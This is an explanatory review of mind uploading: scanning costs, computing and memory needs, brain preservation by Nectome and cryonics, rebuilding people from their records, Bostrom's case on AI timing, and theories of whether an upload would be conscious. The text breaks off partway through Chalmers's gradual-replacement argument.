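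Each microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million to buy, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. If each one worked for four years, the project would need 47,500 of them, at a total cost of $48 billion to $950 billion. djbinder's estimate of about $100 billion is near the bottom of this range. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of running such a machine at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. If the project had to pay those rates, 190,000 microscope-years would cost at least $1.7 trillion, though a factory built for the purpose could presumably run the microscopes for much less.

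The estimate may also be too high because it assumes a scan at 10 nanometres. If 15 nanometres is enough, the scan would take about 56,000 microscope-years.

### Swelling the brain instead

In expansion microscopy, which davidad's plan relies on, technicians soak fixed tissue in the ingredients of a gel, let the gel set, loosen the proteins that hold the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. After a sixteenfold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, so a light microscope can distinguish them.

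LICONN, a method published in 2025, was the first to trace neurons densely this way. Its developers imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in six and a half hours on a standard microscope. At that speed, one microscope would cover 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, nearly five times as long as with electron microscopes.

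djbinder expects a better microscope to bring this down. An instrument called ExA-SPIM captures 946 million voxels a second, compared with about 17 million for LICONN. Dividing 900,000 by 56, the ratio of the two speeds, gives about 16,000 microscope-years. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, enough microscopes to finish in a year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion.

| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Rough cost of equipment | What nobody has demonstrated |
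|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion | A scan of a whole mouse brain |
| Expansion, at LICONN's speed | 900,000 | Not estimated | Samples much larger than a thousandth of a cubic millimetre |
| Expansion, with faster microscopes | 16,000 | $4 billion | Fast imaging of tissue swollen enough to trace |

The machine speeds in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the human totals come from djbinder. The costs are not quite comparable, because the $4 billion is for a scan that takes one year. Doing the same scan over four years would take 4,000 microscopes and cost about $1 billion.

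djbinder's figure of 16,000 microscope-years combines the speed of one method with the resolution of another. ExA-SPIM reached its speed on tissue expanded only three- or fourfold, at a resolution of about 250 nanometres, far too coarse for tracing thin axons. Its developers are working on a lens that could reach 50 to 150 nanometres with more expansion. If the combined method ran at a tenth of the speed djbinder assumes, optical scanning would need 160,000 microscope-years, almost as many as electron microscopy, though on much cheaper machines. davidad's 2023 estimate of 600,000 microscopes for ten years was about 375 times higher than djbinder's, mainly because he assumed a far slower microscope.

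Handling the tissue would also take a lot of labour. djbinder divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each needing four or five days of processing and 1.5 to 2.5 hours of hands-on work. That is up to three million hours of work, or about 1,500 people for a year. Laboratories usually expand sections only 50 to 70 micrometres thick, so they would first have to show that blocks of this size swell evenly. Zanichelli and colleagues list distortion and differences between batches among the unsolved problems.

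Identifying the proteins at each synapse would take extra scans. A light microscope shows four to six proteins per pass, so recording twenty would take about four passes and could raise the cost of the faster method to $16 billion. LICONN's developers may have found a way to limit the extra scans. They trained software to predict the location of some synaptic proteins from the structure alone, and its predictions were accurate on tissue not used in its training.

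The appendices that Claude wrote for djbinder's memo need particular care. One gives the width of a one-millimetre block, swollen sixteenfold, as 16 centimetres and its volume as four litres. The correct figures are 16 millimetres and four millilitres. All the gel in process at one time would fit in about 27 litres, not the 25 to 30 cubic metres that the appendix gives. The mistake overstates the size of the laboratory but does not affect the number of microscopes.

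### X-rays

X-rays pass through thick tissue, so scanning with them could avoid most of the cutting. An Asia-Pacific consortium called SYNAPSE plans to image a whole human brain this way at about ten synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays. It has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to image a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres in 2.3 years.

SYNAPSE's images have a resolution of 300 nanometres, and a scan at 15 nanometres would have 8,000 times as many voxels. SYNAPSE intends to map cells and long-distance connections, and has no plan to map individual synapses. Another group has resolved synapses with X-rays, at better than 40 nanometres, but only in samples tens of micrometres across. djbinder calculates that scanning a whole human brain this way would take millions of years. Combining X-rays with expanded tissue might make it practical to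 scan a whole brain in enough detail to resolve synapses, but so far this proposal is only theoretical.

### Tracing and proofreading

Small tracing errors matter because a one-millimetre axon may pass through 50,000 images. The software makes "split" errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and "merge" errors, which join two neurons.

Correcting these errors by hand used to be by far the most expensive part of the work. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion, as Schons recounts for Asimov Press. Proofreading would therefore cost $100 to $300 for each of the brain's 70 million neurons. Neurons with long, branching axons cost more. One in the mouse cortex could take 40 hours, or $400 at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders charge.

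In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, which greatly reduced this cost. It proposes joins between the fragments, and a second neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, rejects any that would produce an unnatural shape. Schons puts its speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, and Zanichelli and colleagues report an 84-fold improvement. If both figures refer to an hour of a proofreader's time, the old speed was 800 cubic micrometres an hour. At $10 an hour, proofreading a mouse brain would cost about $6 billion at the old speed, close to the bottom of the Wellcome Trust's range, and about $75 million with PATHFINDER.

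Checking a human brain would still take about 18 billion hours, which is nine million people working full time for a year, and would cost $180 billion. The software would have to improve roughly another hundredfold to bring the cost below $2 billion. Google also tested the software on high-quality images from one kind of electron microscope, and it may do worse on other images.

E11 Bio, a nonprofit, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, and each neuron gets its own combination, or barcode. Software can then match two pieces of the same neuron across a gap of hundreds of micrometres, so a damaged section disrupts tracing less. In a 2025 test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

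Barcoding a person would be much harder. Neurons have to make the marker proteins themselves, so doctors would need to infect the brain with a virus while the person was alive. The best virus that Zanichelli and colleagues describe for injection into the blood reaches 5 to 20% of brain cells. Also, 25 markers, each present or absent, give only about 34 million barcodes for 80 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that some 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, though software could separate many of these by their positions.

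Even fully automatic tracing would require a lot of expensive computing. Schons estimates that 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI, could process a mouse scan in one to two years. Scaled up to a human brain, that is 2.4 to 4.8 million GPU-years, which would cost $42–84 billion at the $2 an hour that djbinder assumes for an advanced AI chip. djbinder expects the tracing software to cost less than the microscopes. That would hold for electron microscopes, but on Schons's figures, tracing the cheap optical scan would cost at least ten times as much as the microscopes.

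Storage would add less to the cost. At two bytes a voxel, a human scan would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, around 15% of all the digital storage that Zanichelli and colleagues think existed in 2025. Software can now compress such images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce the scan to about 19 exabytes. djbinder estimates that storing 10 exabytes for a year would cost $2.4 billion in the cloud, or $100–500 million on the project's own hardware. The finished wiring diagram would take up only about two petabytes (0.002 exabytes), at roughly 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses.

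Together, these costs give a wide range for the whole job. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that the cost of a finished neuron will fall towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, a human map would cost $86 billion, close to Schons's estimate for the first one. He expects later maps to cost tens of billions, because the microscopes would already exist.

### Computing power

The computing power needed to run an emulation depends on how much detail the model includes. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues narrow that range by estimating the requirements of two kinds of model. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point, as Shiu's fly model does, and needs roughly 0.3 million operations a second per neuron. The more detailed one needs about 3.5 million. It divides each neuron into five compartments, so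 that one branch can behave differently from another, and includes equations for the ion channels that produce each spike.

For 86 billion neurons, that is 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for the simple model and 3 × 10¹⁷ for the detailed one. The 170 trillion synapses take far more, 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in the detailed model. Each synapse takes about eight operations per step, with 10,000 steps a second. Replacing the detailed neurons with simple points, while keeping the same synapses, would cut the total by only about 2%.

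Both models leave out long-term learning, chemicals that act outside synapses, and brain cells other than neurons. Dividing each neuron into more compartments would also increase the computation required. These figures are therefore estimates for two convenient models, not an upper limit.

djbinder works out how many Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, the detailed model would need. An H100's headline speed comes from circuits designed to multiply large tables of numbers, which suit AI but not the irregular wiring of a brain. Its general-purpose circuits manage 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the emulation would need about 209,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a human emulation with xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that they rate at over 10²⁰ operations a second. On djbinder's figure, Colossus would supply only about half of what the model needs.

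### Why memory becomes the limit

Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. Each synapse takes up about 16 bytes of memory. Reading every synapse 10,000 times a second would mean moving 27 exabytes a second. An H100 can read only about three terabytes a second from its memory, so the emulation would need about nine million chips.

Most of that reading is unnecessary, because a synapse does nothing until a spike reaches it, so an event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire about once a second, this cuts the work at each synapse from 80,000 operations a second to about 100. Reading memory is then no longer the main problem, but the whole emulation speeds up by less, perhaps 10 to 50 times, because the neurons still need updating at every step and the chips still have to send each other spikes.

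The chips must still store every synapse, active or not. To allow for learning, djbinder doubles the space for each synapse to 32 bytes, which brings the total to about five petabytes. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes. One H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the synapses alone require about 40,000 of them. The two cheaper estimates assume engineers can also delete the weakest synapses.

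| Assumption | Memory | H100 chips | Cost per hour, at $2 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every synapse | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Delete some weak synapses | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Delete most weak synapses | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

At $40,000 an hour, running one person for a year would cost about $350 million, so after about eleven years the computing would have cost more than the $4 billion scan. The hourly figure is a central estimate that depends on deleting synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. The deleted synapses might hold some of the person's memories.

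Newer chips would help because they hold more data. About 12,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, with 288 gigabytes each, could store every synapse, though each chip costs more to rent. But memory has improved much more slowly than processing. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer from the early 2000s, with El Capitan, one of the fastest in 2024. El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory.

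The number of uploads that could run at once would also be small at first. *AI 2027* forecast the equivalent of 100 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2027. If 1% of them ran emulations, they could emulate 50 people at once.

Moving data between chips also limits an upload's speed to about five times that of a living brain. All 20,000 chips have to finish each step, which represents 100 microseconds of brain time, before any can start the next. Calculating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the chips to exchange spikes. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculation. Adding chips would shorten the calculation but raise the hourly cost.

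### The largest simulation so far

The closest test so far is a simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai, published in 2024. It contained 86 billion simplified neurons and ran on 14,012 GPUs. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took up to about ten hours.

Schons blames the connections between the chips, which spent most of their time waiting for each other's messages. The simulation was also much easier than an emulation would be. Its neurons had about 600 synapses each, five to ten times fewer than in a human brain, and its regions were connected roughly according to an MRI scan of one of the researchers, Jianfeng Feng. The GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or about 0.2 petabytes in total, a tenth of what djbinder's central estimate requires. So the run is useful for testing communication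 between thousands of chips, but it is a poor guide to the cost of an upload.

The estimate also assumes that chips will run event-driven programs efficiently at this scale. Zanichelli and colleagues note that few GPU programs support this yet, and published tests cover only single chips. djbinder calls traffic between chips the biggest unknown in the calculation. If neurons fired three times a second instead of once, the saving at each synapse would fall from about 800-fold to 270-fold.

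Training an ordinary neural network to imitate a finished emulation might be cheaper. A central estimate of the computing needed to match what the brain does is 10¹⁵ operations a second, hundreds of times less than djbinder's event-driven emulation would use. djbinder thinks the network could probably imitate a few seconds of behaviour but doubts it would capture how someone's beliefs change over years. Training it might require running the original emulation for years of its own experience, which would be expensive and possibly cruel. The network would also be what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation of the person, with the weaknesses of a simulation.

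### Scanning a living brain

Every scanning method that captures enough detail requires dead tissue. MRI is far too coarse, and light scatters in brain tissue. Two-photon microscopes, which use infrared light to reach deeper than ordinary ones, can pick out features about one micrometre across, but only to a depth of about a millimetre. X-rays go deeper, but sharper images need higher doses, and the dose for synapse-level detail would destroy living cells. Researchers who image synapses with X-rays use frozen tissue embedded in radiation-resistant resin.

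djbinder's argument that no known signal could safely carry enough information out of living tissue is convincing for a scan that sends out raw images, since these come to around 10²¹ bytes. It is less convincing for a device that could read each synapse on the spot and send out only the result. The finished wiring diagram is about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits. Sent over a year, that is about 540 million bits a second, which a good home internet connection can carry.

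The best counter-proposal is therefore to put the sensors inside the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues mention "neural dust", a speculative idea for tiny implanted sensors, as the one conceivable way to record from every neuron in a mouse. For uploading, such sensors would have to get within reach of 170 trillion synapses without disturbing them. They would also have to work quickly, because synapses change over hours and days, and a map that took a year would mix synapses recorded months apart. Finishing in a day would mean sending out about 200 billion bits a second, and nobody has built sensors that could meet these requirements.

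DNA barcoding would replace the microscope. Viruses would give every neuron its own genetic sequence, and researchers would work out which neurons connect by reading the sequences found together at synapses. The method is promising because machines that read DNA have become so cheap. But it currently maps detailed connections for only hundreds of neurons, and it loses much of the information about shape and proteins that a microscope provides. The patient would still die, because researchers have to dissect the brain to collect the sequences.

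## Whether the dead could be brought back

Because a detailed scan needs dead tissue, engineers could in principle scan a brain that had spent a century in a freezer. Some people hope that an AI could also rebuild someone who left no brain, only letters, photographs and recordings. Writers often call both ideas "resurrection", but the evidence for them is very different. Researchers have made real progress in preserving a brain's structure, while rebuilding a mind from records is limited by a shortage of information that better engineering may not fix.

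### Preserving a brain

Cryonics is storing people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Aurelia Song's *Brain Freeze*, in Asterisk, describes the usual procedure. Song co-founded the preservation company Nectome, which competes with the older providers. Members of Alcor, one of the two largest providers, wear a bracelet with instructions to cool the body, inject a blood thinner, continue chest compressions and call the company. Alcor's team connects the body to a heart bypass machine and replaces the blood with a clear solution. The team then slowly pumps in a cryoprotectant, a mixture that includes antifreeze. At around −135°C the brain becomes a kind of glass, with few or no ice crystals to tear the cells.

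The cryoprotectant itself damages the brain by drawing water out of the cells and shrinking the tissue. An abstract that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted describes rabbit brains with no visible ice damage but enough shrinkage to obscure their fine anatomy. Samples of human cortex treated with the same solution had mostly intact cells and synapses, and diluting the solution restored the normal shape of some neurons. The shrinkage may therefore hide the wiring without destroying it. Song replies that nobody has shown, even under ideal conditions, that researchers can trace connections through a brain preserved this way.

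Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy tried to solve this by chemically fixing the brain first. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, they pump in glutaraldehyde, a relative of formaldehyde that bonds proteins together and so holds the cells' structure in place. They can then add the cryoprotectant slowly enough to avoid crushing the cells, and cool the brain for storage.

The method won two prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation, for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. The foundation required entrants to preserve the whole brain's connectome. It published some of the evidence in *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*. The judges, who included Sebastian Seung, the defender of connectomes in the Columbia debate, followed neurons through samples from randomly chosen regions. Nobody could image the whole brain, so they had to assume the rest was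 as well preserved. The images also don't distinguish individual proteins, and an emulation may need that detail.

### The minutes after death

The prize-winning animals were under anaesthesia when Song began pumping in the fixative, so their brains never went without blood. The law doesn't allow this procedure on a person until they have been pronounced dead. The delay matters because, without oxygen, the cells lining the brain's smallest blood vessels swell and trap blood cells, and a preservative pumped in later can't reach the tissue beyond them. Neurons take hours to break down, but tissue that the preservative never reaches goes on decaying.

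Song puts the limit at twelve minutes. A study of pigs suggested about fourteen, but this rests on three animals. Preservation succeeded in one after 13.8 minutes without blood flow and failed in two after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of how well fluid flows through a brain after circulation stops. It found that flow gets worse quickly with delay, but it found no consistent cut-off. Some studies achieved partial flow after 30 or even 60 minutes, often by cooling the brain or using drugs. The review reached this result even though one of its four authors works for Nectome, which had some interest in a clear limit that only a planned procedure could meet.

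Partial flow is still a poor result for uploading, because a scan can't recover decayed regions. The best whole human brain Song had preserved by March 2026 came from a donor whose preservation began about 90 minutes after death. Some regions received no fixative, and the neuroscientist who founded the prize judged that connections couldn't be traced even in a region that did. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, a case report, describes a woman's brain that pathologists removed 20 hours after her death and soaked in fixative for two weeks. They could still make out synapses, but the surrounding tissue had many small holes.

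Most cryonics clients are probably preserved in worse condition than the 90-minute donor. *Nectome All That I Know* (2026), written by a visitor to Nectome, estimates that most are preserved more than a day after legal death. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute have each preserved about 250 people in roughly 50 years.

### What Nectome sells

Nectome's solution is to schedule the death, so it offers preservation only to terminally ill people who use medical aid in dying, in which a doctor prescribes drugs that the patient takes to end their own life (Song, 2026, *Less Dead*). In Oregon, where Nectome plans to work, two doctors must agree that the patient has less than six months to live, and at least fifteen days must normally pass between the first request and the prescription.

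The patient drinks the life-ending drugs in a home-like setting with family nearby. A nurse pronounces death, perhaps 50 minutes later, and the team starts surgery at once. Nectome preserves the whole body, which can go to an open-casket funeral before being stored at −32°C. Clients can leave instructions refusing destructive uploading, asking to wait until a thousand other people have tried it, or asking for cremation if Nectome is about to lose control of the body.

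Nectome's launch price is $250,000, though early buyers could pay $100,000. *Services*, from the non-profit Sparks Brain Preservation, lists a chemically fixed brain at $45,000. Sparks also sends technicians out after ordinary deaths, which Nectome refuses to do.

By April 2026 Nectome had succeeded with pigs but had not yet carried out its full procedure on a client. The pigs were young and healthy and had not died slowly from a lethal drink. The visitor, who was impressed enough to buy two discount cards, gave a 45% chance that in at least a quarter of human cases something would go wrong that made full preservation impossible. In May, according to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026), the company planned to invite terminally ill volunteers. Ethicists warned that a commercial service that depends on assisted dying raises questions about consent.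 A patient who believes that revival is likely might choose to die sooner.

Buyers have also had no independent way to compare providers. The Brain Preservation Foundation, which ran the prize, now plans to accredit providers, according to its *Setting standards for brain preservation quality*.

### Nobody has read a memory from a preserved brain

Song says that Nectome keeps all the information that revival would need. This claim depends on the observation in animals that the synapses survive and researchers can trace the neurons they belong to, and on the theory that these structures hold long-term memory. The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed were divided over whether anyone could ever decode a memory from these structures.

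Nobody has yet decoded a preserved brain. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended its research contract with Nectome in 2018, it said that nobody knew whether any method could preserve all the kinds of molecules involved in memory, or whether anyone could recreate a person's consciousness (Startups Magazine, 2023). In 2015 the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks had called the prospect of reviving or simulating a preserved person an "abjectly false hope" (Fortune, 2018). His verdict looks too strong now that researchers have preserved the structure of a whole pig brain, but MIT's doubt about memory still stands.

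The trained-fly test could settle part of this if the team preserved the flies by Nectome's method before scanning them.

Glutaraldehyde forms bonds that stop cells from working, and nobody knows how to undo them throughout a brain, so a fixed brain is much better suited to scanning than to biological revival. Ordinary freezing leaves more hope of reviving the brain itself. Future Timeline (2026) notes that in 2025 a separate team restored electrical activity in small pieces of frozen mouse brain.

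The date of the first upload matters less to a preserved person than to a living one, because a preserved person can wait until 2125 as well as until 2035. But somebody must keep the freezer running, and Nectome began 2026 with less than a year's spending in the bank, by the visitor's estimate. It plans to hand its clients to a separate non-profit with an endowment for each of them. If that organisation had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting ten years but only a 37% chance of lasting a hundred. Preservation is therefore more likely to work if the forecasts of early uploading are right, as long as the AI that brings uploading forward doesn't also kill everyone.

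### Rebuilding a person from what they left

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has kept boxes of letters, music and household papers that belonged to his father, a musician who died in 1970. With no preserved brain to scan, he hopes that a future AI will combine this material with his own memories to recreate something very close to the man he knew.

In *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, Turchin and Chernyakov call this idea digital immortality and place it in a list that starts with cryonics and becomes steadily more speculative.

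| Approach | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation before death | Freezing or fixing the brain; collecting personal data; tuning a computer model of someone while they can still correct it | People acting in time |
| Reconstruction by superintelligence | Simulating a person until the simulation fits the traces they left | Computers the size of planets, or larger |
| New physics | Sending a tiny robot into the past to copy a brain | Discoveries that may be impossible |
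| Partial resurrection | A copy with only some of the original's information | Agreement that a partial match counts |

They conclude that some form of resurrection is inevitable if technology advances far enough. That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as resurrection, since their list includes copies that share only part of the original.

The main objection is that many different minds would have left the same records. Two soldiers could write identical cheerful letters home, one because he is cheerful and the other because he is terrified but wants to spare his parents. An AI that has only the letters can use what it knows about soldiers to estimate which man is more likely to have written them, but it can't tell which one did. Greater intelligence doesn't help once the AI has extracted everything the letters contain.

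If a man left a million words of letters, a few thousand pages, they would hold about ten million bits of information, at roughly ten bits a word. Turchin and Chernyakov guess that a faithful copy needs between a gigabyte and a petabyte. Even a gigabyte is eight billion bits, 800 times more than the letters hold. Each missing bit doubles the number of minds that fit the letters, so that number would be more than two billion digits long. Knowledge of human nature would make some of these minds far more likely than others, and films and photographs would rule some out, but a great many would remain.

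Defenders reasonably reply that the copy need not be exact, since people forget things constantly and remain themselves. Turchin and Chernyakov suggest that a copy is close enough if it differs from the original by no more than a person changes overnight. They also think the core of a person's identity may take up only a few megabytes. If so, a large archive could contain a good part of it, especially if the person deliberately recorded the right things.

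The comparison with sleep works better for lost details than for invented ones. Someone who wakes up having forgotten yesterday's lunch has only lost a memory, but an AI reconstructing a person would have to invent any part of their childhood that the records didn't cover. Turchin and Chernyakov discuss filling these gaps at random. They argue that if there are many parallel worlds, every possible version would appear in one of them, including the right one. Even so, a family in any particular world would almost certainly get a wrong copy.

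The family would also be poor judges of the result. The AI would have built the copy to fit their memories, so their recognising it would prove only that it fit them. Whether a copy that satisfied everyone would be the dead person is a separate question, which also arises for perfect copies.

Records could be more useful alongside a damaged brain. In the comments on *Nectome All That I Know*, one reader suggested reconstructing the wiring from the brain and then using diaries and recordings to check the result. If the emulation remembered a holiday recorded only in a diary the AI had not seen, that would be strong evidence that the memory came from the brain.

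### Memorial chatbots

People can already buy chatbots that imitate the dead. A company gives a language model someone's messages, and sometimes recordings of their voice, and the program answers in their style. These chatbots are related to the "mindclones" that the executive Martine Rothblatt proposed in a 2014 book, though hers were supposed to be conscious. ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a repost from MIT Technology Review, lists the current status of mindclones as "Available in unconscious formats".

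A memorial chatbot only has to produce plausible next words, and it doesn't use a brain. The reconstruction that Turchin and Chernyakov envision would instead search for the mind that best explains a person's records, including what the person thought but never wrote down. Kurzweil's family built a more cautious chatbot that answers questions with sentences his father wrote, which keeps it from inventing memories but also from saying anything new. Better chatbots may comfort the bereaved, but they are not progress towards uploading, because they reveal nothing about how a brain stores a person's memories.

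### Preservation as a reason to slow down AI

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026) uses this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to argue against long delays, and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, their risk of death falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it gives the longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so any risk below 97% is worth taking. His later models allow for waiting while AI becomes safer. In many of them, the best choice is to develop the technology quickly and then pause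 for months or a few years before using it fully. He considers only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for other work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom criticises the conclusion and worries that politicians might take it literally.

In 2026, supporters of brain preservation answered Bostrom while accepting most of his reasoning. In his analogy, the surgery looks attractive because the disease is certain to kill. The supporters argued that if doctors could preserve dying patients reliably, delaying AI would no longer deprive those patients of their only chance, and governments could take longer to make AI safe. They think fear of death is the most respectable reason AI companies could give for hurrying, though they don't claim it is the companies' main motive.

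A simple extension of Bostrom's model can test this. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and ten more years of safety work would cut the risk to 5%. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 22% would die during the wait. If c is the share of them who are preserved and p is the chance that revival works, a person's chance of reaching the long life after a ten-year wait is 0.95 × (0.78 + 0.22 × c × p).

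| Choice | Chance of reaching the long life |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% |
| Wait ten years, nobody preserved | 74% |
| Wait, everyone who dies preserved, 10% chance of revival | 76% |
| Wait, everyone preserved, 25% chance | 79% |
| Wait, everyone preserved, 40% chance | 82% |
| Wait, half preserved, 40% chance | 78% |

Waiting is the better choice if revival has at least a 29% chance of working and everyone who dies is preserved. If ten years of work cut the risk only to 10%, the chance would have to be at least 50%. The argument is therefore sound in principle, but it holds only if preservation is fairly reliable and nearly universal.

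Bostrom tested a more extreme case, in which the death rate falls to one in 1,400 a year as soon as superintelligence is ready but before anyone launches it. The best pause grew longer, though not dramatically. One reason is that most of the safety gains in his model come early in the pause. Another is that he discounts the future by 3% a year, so people lose by waiting even if they don't die. With a 1.5% discount rate, the best pause became much longer when AI was very dangerous to begin with. Preserved people would not experience the delay, which is a reason to use a lower rate for them, but everyone still alive would.

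The effect also depends on age. With the same risks, someone with 60 years left does slightly better by waiting, even without preservation. Someone with five years left has an 80% chance if the launch happens now, but a 46% chance if they wait and would be preserved at death with a 40% chance of revival. They would need an 82% chance of revival to prefer the delay. Preservation would therefore change the choice mainly for people in middle age. The very old and the dying, who have most to gain from a quick launch, would still favour one.

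The visitor to Nectome also thinks that fewer than 50 people a year are cryopreserved worldwide, out of about 62 million who die. Nectome's method can't be used after a sudden death, and most countries don't allow assisted dying. The visitor guesses that the procedure would cost $50,000 per person and long-term storage $30,000. At those prices, preserving everyone who dies would cost about $5 trillion a year, before any savings from scale.

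## Whether a copy would be conscious and the same person

In the argument that brain preservation would make it safer to delay AI, every revived patient counts as having survived. For most of them, revival would mean running a program built from a scan of their brain. The argument therefore assumes that the program would be conscious and that it would be the same person as the patient. These are separate assumptions, since an identical twin is conscious but is a different person, and people remain themselves while unconscious under general anaesthetic.

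People who think no computer model could be the person need to be right only that it would not be conscious or that it would be someone else. Someone who accepts that machines can be conscious can still hold that the copy would be a new person. Philosophers on both sides usually assume a perfect emulation, so doubts about how faithful a real one would be are additional to the doubts they discuss.

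### Functionalism

Consciousness here means having experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the ache of a bad knee. Functionalists hold that a system has experiences because of how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, worry and efforts to make it stop. A silicon system in a state with all the same causes and effects would be in pain too. A good enough emulation would then be conscious, since its states would affect one another as the brain's do.

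Chalmers thinks functionalist theories are closer to the truth than biological ones, though he doubts that physical facts alone explain experience. Someone could know everything about the physical workings of a mouse and still wonder what it is like to be one. But he sees no reason to think that neurons can produce experience and silicon can't, since nobody knows how neurons do it.

He also distinguishes properties that depend on what a thing is made of, such as wetness, from properties that depend only on how it is organised, such as being a computer. A simulated computer is therefore a computer, although a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Much of the argument about uploads is over which kind of property consciousness is.

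### Storms, circuits and living bodies

The philosopher John Searle used the storm to argue the opposite in 1980. He said we shouldn't expect a computer model of a mind to understand or feel anything, just as we don't expect a computer model of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. Searle thought brains cause consciousness through their biology, as stomachs digest food. Massimo Pigliucci's *Mind uploading* (2014), a reply to Chalmers, also treats consciousness as a biological process and compares it to photosynthesis, which a program can model in every step without making any sugar.

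These examples show that simulating a process does not usually produce what the process itself produces. But sometimes it does. For example, a program that adds up a restaurant bill produces a real total. Searle and Pigliucci therefore need a further reason to think that consciousness is like sugar, which a simulation does not produce, rather than like a sum, which it does. Every known conscious being has had a living brain, which is some evidence for their view, but nobody has built a good brain emulation to compare.

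Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, offers such a reason. It measures how much a physical system is more than the sum of its parts. Roughly, a researcher calculates what the system's present state implies about its past and future, then repeats the calculation with the system split in two where the split changes the result least. The difference is the integrated information, written Φ (phi), and Tononi identifies consciousness with it. A system has a Φ of zero if it divides into two independent halves or if its signals travel only forwards, with no feedback.

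Φ depends on the physical circuit, not on the program. A chip has the same layout whether it is running a spreadsheet or an emulated brain, and each of its transistors directly affects only a few others. Supporters of the theory conclude that an ordinary computer breaks up into many tiny systems with hardly any Φ each. If so, an upload running on tens of thousands of AI chips could describe its childhood in detail without feeling anything. The theory does allow for conscious machines, because a chip with physical connections laid out like a brain's could have a high Φ. Under the theory, a conscious upload would therefore need special hardware.

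In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that, under integrated information theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing intelligent, would have more integrated information than a human brain. Tononi accepted this and said that such a grid would be conscious. Most people would sooner give up the theory than accept this, and doubts about the theory also apply to its conclusion about computers.

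The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. A brain's most basic job is to keep an animal alive by predicting and controlling things like its temperature, heartbeat and blood chemistry. Seth argues that emotions and the feeling of being somebody are how this control feels from the inside. He also doubts that anyone could separate a brain's software from its hardware. A program can move from one computer to another, but a living cell constantly rebuilds the parts that do its work, so what it does is hard to separate from what it is.

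Functionalists can reply that engineers could emulate the body too, including its heartbeat and blood chemistry. Seth would answer that a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive, which is the same point Searle makes with the simulated storm. Seth also offers an account of why life might matter to experience, which makes the comparison with sugar more plausible. But his account is about why living things came to have feelings, and it doesn't show that nothing else could have them.

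Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of the MIT researchers whose views the McGovern Institute collected, accepts that a very detailed simulation might be conscious. She is still sceptical, partly because no theory of consciousness is good enough for anyone to trust a measurement of it, and a measure that worked on people might not work on machines.

### Replacing one neuron at a time

The best argument that an upload would be conscious uses gradual replacement, in which tiny machines take over from neurons one by one. It appears in Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, and again in the 2014 chapter. The steps are:

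1. A machine can duplicate everything a neuron does to the cells around it.
2. If every replacement does this, the person behaves just as before and goes on saying that she is conscious.
3. As the replacement proceeds, her consciousness must either vanish at a single step, fade over many steps or stay as it was.
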